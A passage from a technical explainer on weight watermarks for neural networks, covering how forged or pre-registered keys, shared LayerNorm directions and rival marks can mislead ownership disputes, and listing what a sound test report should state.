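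A commitment also doesn't show how many others the claimant made. Someone could register 31,600 random keys today, wait for other people to release models, and open only the commitment whose key reaches a score of 4. Riaño and colleagues warn about this. The judge should ask how many keys the claimant registered and multiply the p-value by that number, as for a scan of many suspects. A claimant who registers under several names can hide the true number, so a high threshold is safer. Even with a billion registered keys, the chance that any of them would reach a score of 10 on a given innocent model is less than one in 100 trillion.

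### Keys that match models nobody has trained yet

An early date doesn't prove ownership if the evidence would match almost any model. *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength*, which introduced a trigger watermark in 2018, includes in its definition of security the requirement that nobody can prepare a key in advance and use it to claim models they have never seen. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution*, broke this requirement for that scheme and five others. They altered images slightly so that several of their own models misclassified them, expecting other people's models to make the same mistakes. Amazon's face-analysis service, Rekognition, gave the predicted wrong answer on 68% of the images, above the usual threshold of 42% for the 2018 scheme.

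The same trick works on weights only if unrelated models share a direction. LayerNorm weights, the scale factors that keep a network's intermediate values in a workable range, share one because they are mostly positive. In January 2026 the head of the Korean start-up Sionic AI accused another company, Upstage, of deriving its model Solar Open 100B from the Chinese model GLM-4.5-Air. Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled* reports that he cited a 96.8% similarity between some of the two models' LayerNorm weights. Upstage presented its training logs and checkpoints to about 70 people from industry and government the next day, Digital Today reported, and the accuser apologised the day after.

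Sionic AI's *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited* then compared the models again. The raw cosine between Solar and GLM averaged 0.95, but Microsoft's unrelated Phi model scored 0.99 with both. Subtracting each vector's mean lowered the similarity between Solar and GLM to 0.01. The similarity between GLM and INTELLECT-3, which its developers openly fine-tuned from GLM, stayed at about 1.

That dispute involved no secret key, but a forger could build one from the same pattern. A key with 4,096 equal positive entries would have a cosine of at least about 0.95 with a typical layer of Solar's or GLM's LayerNorm weights, giving a z-score of about 60. The forger could have registered it years before either model existed. Requiring keys to be generated from a seed by a public rule blocks such a key. Liu, Zhang and colleagues also suggest that the judge train some independent models and reject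 any claim that succeeds against them too.

### Wrong keys and matching bits

In the invalid-key trials reported in LineageMark, ELLMark accepted 176 of 200 invalid keys at a threshold of 75% matching bits, while LineageMark accepted one. Zhang and colleagues also report that, with ELLMark, wrong keys recovered 77% of the bits on average and correct keys 80%, so a match was almost no evidence of who held the correct key.

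The message has 32 bits, so the threshold is 24 matches. If each bit of a wrong key had an independent 50% chance of matching, 0.35% of wrong keys would pass, or 0.7 in 200 trials, which is consistent with LineageMark's single false positive. But a forger who tried random keys would find one that passed after about 286 attempts on average. The genuine marks usually matched on all 32 bits, and on at least 29 after the weights were rounded to 4 bits. A threshold of 29 would have accepted them and reduced a wrong key's chance of passing to about one in 780,000.

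LineageMark and ELLMark count matching bits, so a score of 0.75 in those papers is the fraction of bits that match, not a cosine similarity. With a properly random key and a million weights, a cosine of 0.75 would be a z-score of 750, and a cosine of 0.006 is already significant. But when LayerNorm weights were compared without a random key, a score of 0.95 was not evidence of ownership. Each score has to be compared with the scores from wrong keys or unrelated models, so a claimant should report those too.

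These trials assume that the claimant fixed the message beforehand. Otherwise, a claimant could read 32 bits from any model with an arbitrary key, announce those bits as the message, and get a perfect match. The commitment must therefore cover the message as well as the key, unless the message is derived from the key.

### NeuralMark: a watermark hashed from its key

Yao and colleagues take the second route in their method, NeuralMark:

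1. The owner draws a secret matrix of random numbers and hashes it into 256 bits, which become the watermark.
2. The owner writes out the chosen weights in a row, repeats the 256 bits along it and keeps only the weights that line up with a 1. Four rounds of this leave about one weight in 16.
3. The owner averages the remaining weights in groups and trains the network until these averages, multiplied by the secret matrix, reproduce the 256 bits.

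A judge recomputes the hash, repeats the selection on the suspect model and counts the matching bits. Changing any entry of the matrix changes about half of the watermark's bits, and therefore which weights are selected, so a forger can no longer gradually adjust the matrix until the bits match.

The choice of weights must also depend on the hash. If claimants could choose the weights freely, they could hash a simple matrix and then pick weights whose signs match the resulting bits. For a cosine test, the public rule should fix the layers and positions as well as the direction.

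NeuralMark declares a match above 88.29%, or at least 227 of the 256 bits. If the hash behaves like coin tosses, a forged key has less than one chance in 2¹²⁸ of reaching that threshold, which is about as strict as a z-score threshold of 13. In the experiments, ten randomly forged watermarks matched about 49% of the bits, but ten attempts can only reveal a gross failure. The security claim depends on the hash function and on nobody finding a shortcut for forging keys.

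Yao and colleagues also trained a second watermark into marked image classifiers to test whether it would erase the original. All of NeuralMark's original bits survived when the second mark was weighted 1,000 times as heavily as normal, while the scheme of Uchida and colleagues kept 54%, close to chance. More aggressive training, at a learning rate of 0.01, left 92% of NeuralMark's bits intact and reduced the classifier's accuracy from 93.7% to 91.6%. A rate of 0.1 erased the mark but reduced accuracy to 75%. The second watermark could always be read perfectly, so most of these classifiers ended up with two valid marks.

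### Two marks in one model

Suppose a thief adds a mark along their own key u′ to a stolen copy. Both the owner's key and u′ now score high on that copy. Comparing when each party registered a hash of their model settles who was first, because nobody can register the hash of a file they don't yet have. Comparing when they registered their keys doesn't, because the thief may have registered u′ years ago without any particular model in mind. *DAWN* (2019) treats the model whose commitment appeared first as the original.

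The judge can also test each side's registered model with the other side's key. The owner's model carries only the owner's mark, while the thief's model carries both. Yao and colleagues argue, as does *Evaluating the Robustness of Trigger Set-Based Watermarks Embedded in Deep Neural Networks* (2021), that a thief who could produce a working model without the owner's mark would have used that model instead.

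A thief can defeat this comparison by inventing a base: they subtract 0.12u′ from the owner's released model and present the result as the original. The owner's true base differs from this fake by 0.12u′ − 0.12u, which has a cosine of 0.71 with u′. The owner's key scores just as high on the fake. Since each side can find its own mark in the other's "original", only dated hashes of the two files can show which came first. If neither side has them, the judge needs other evidence, such as the training logs and checkpoints that Upstage showed.

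### Marks that the suspect inherited legitimately

A model can also carry a genuine mark with permission. If a company marks a base model and releases it under an open licence, every fine-tuned version should test positive. If two firms build on it, both their models will carry the mark, even though neither firm copied the other. Li and Shen (2025), in *Robust and Hard-to-Remove GNN Watermarking via Topological Invariant Perception*, note more generally that a passing test supports a claim about a model's origin but doesn't by itself establish legal ownership.

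Using a different key for each release helps separate these cases. A suspect model that carries the public release's mark but not the private version's probably came from the public release. The owner can also subtract the public release's weights, instead of the unmarked base's, from the suspect's. This cancels the public mark and leaves any mark added later.

LineageMark is designed to let one model carry several legitimate marks. Zhang and colleagues had successive contributors fine-tune and mark the same model. They then read all the marks without error, with up to 12 in one model. Each contributor can prove that they contributed, but the marks don't show the order in which people added them. What each contributor may demand depends on the licences.

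### What a test report should state

A complete report lets a sceptical reader repeat the test and look for each of these problems. It should state:

- the hash of the suspect file, how the owner obtained it and why they suspected it;
- the rule that generates the key, the date of the commitment, who timestamped it and what it covers;
- the layers, the order of the weights and any method for realigning neurons;
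- whether the test vector is the raw weights or a difference, with the hash and date of any base;
- how many keys, models, versions and methods the owner tried, including those that found nothing;
- the cosine, the number of weights, the z-score and the p-value, with any correction for multiple tests;
- how the owner obtained the null distribution, with every reference and decoy score;
- the threshold, when the owner set it, and whether its false-positive rate is over keys or over models;
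- the score of an untouched marked copy and the expected miss rate;
- the scores of the suspect's known ancestors, the licences that apply to them and any rival marks;
- the code that produces these numbers from the files.
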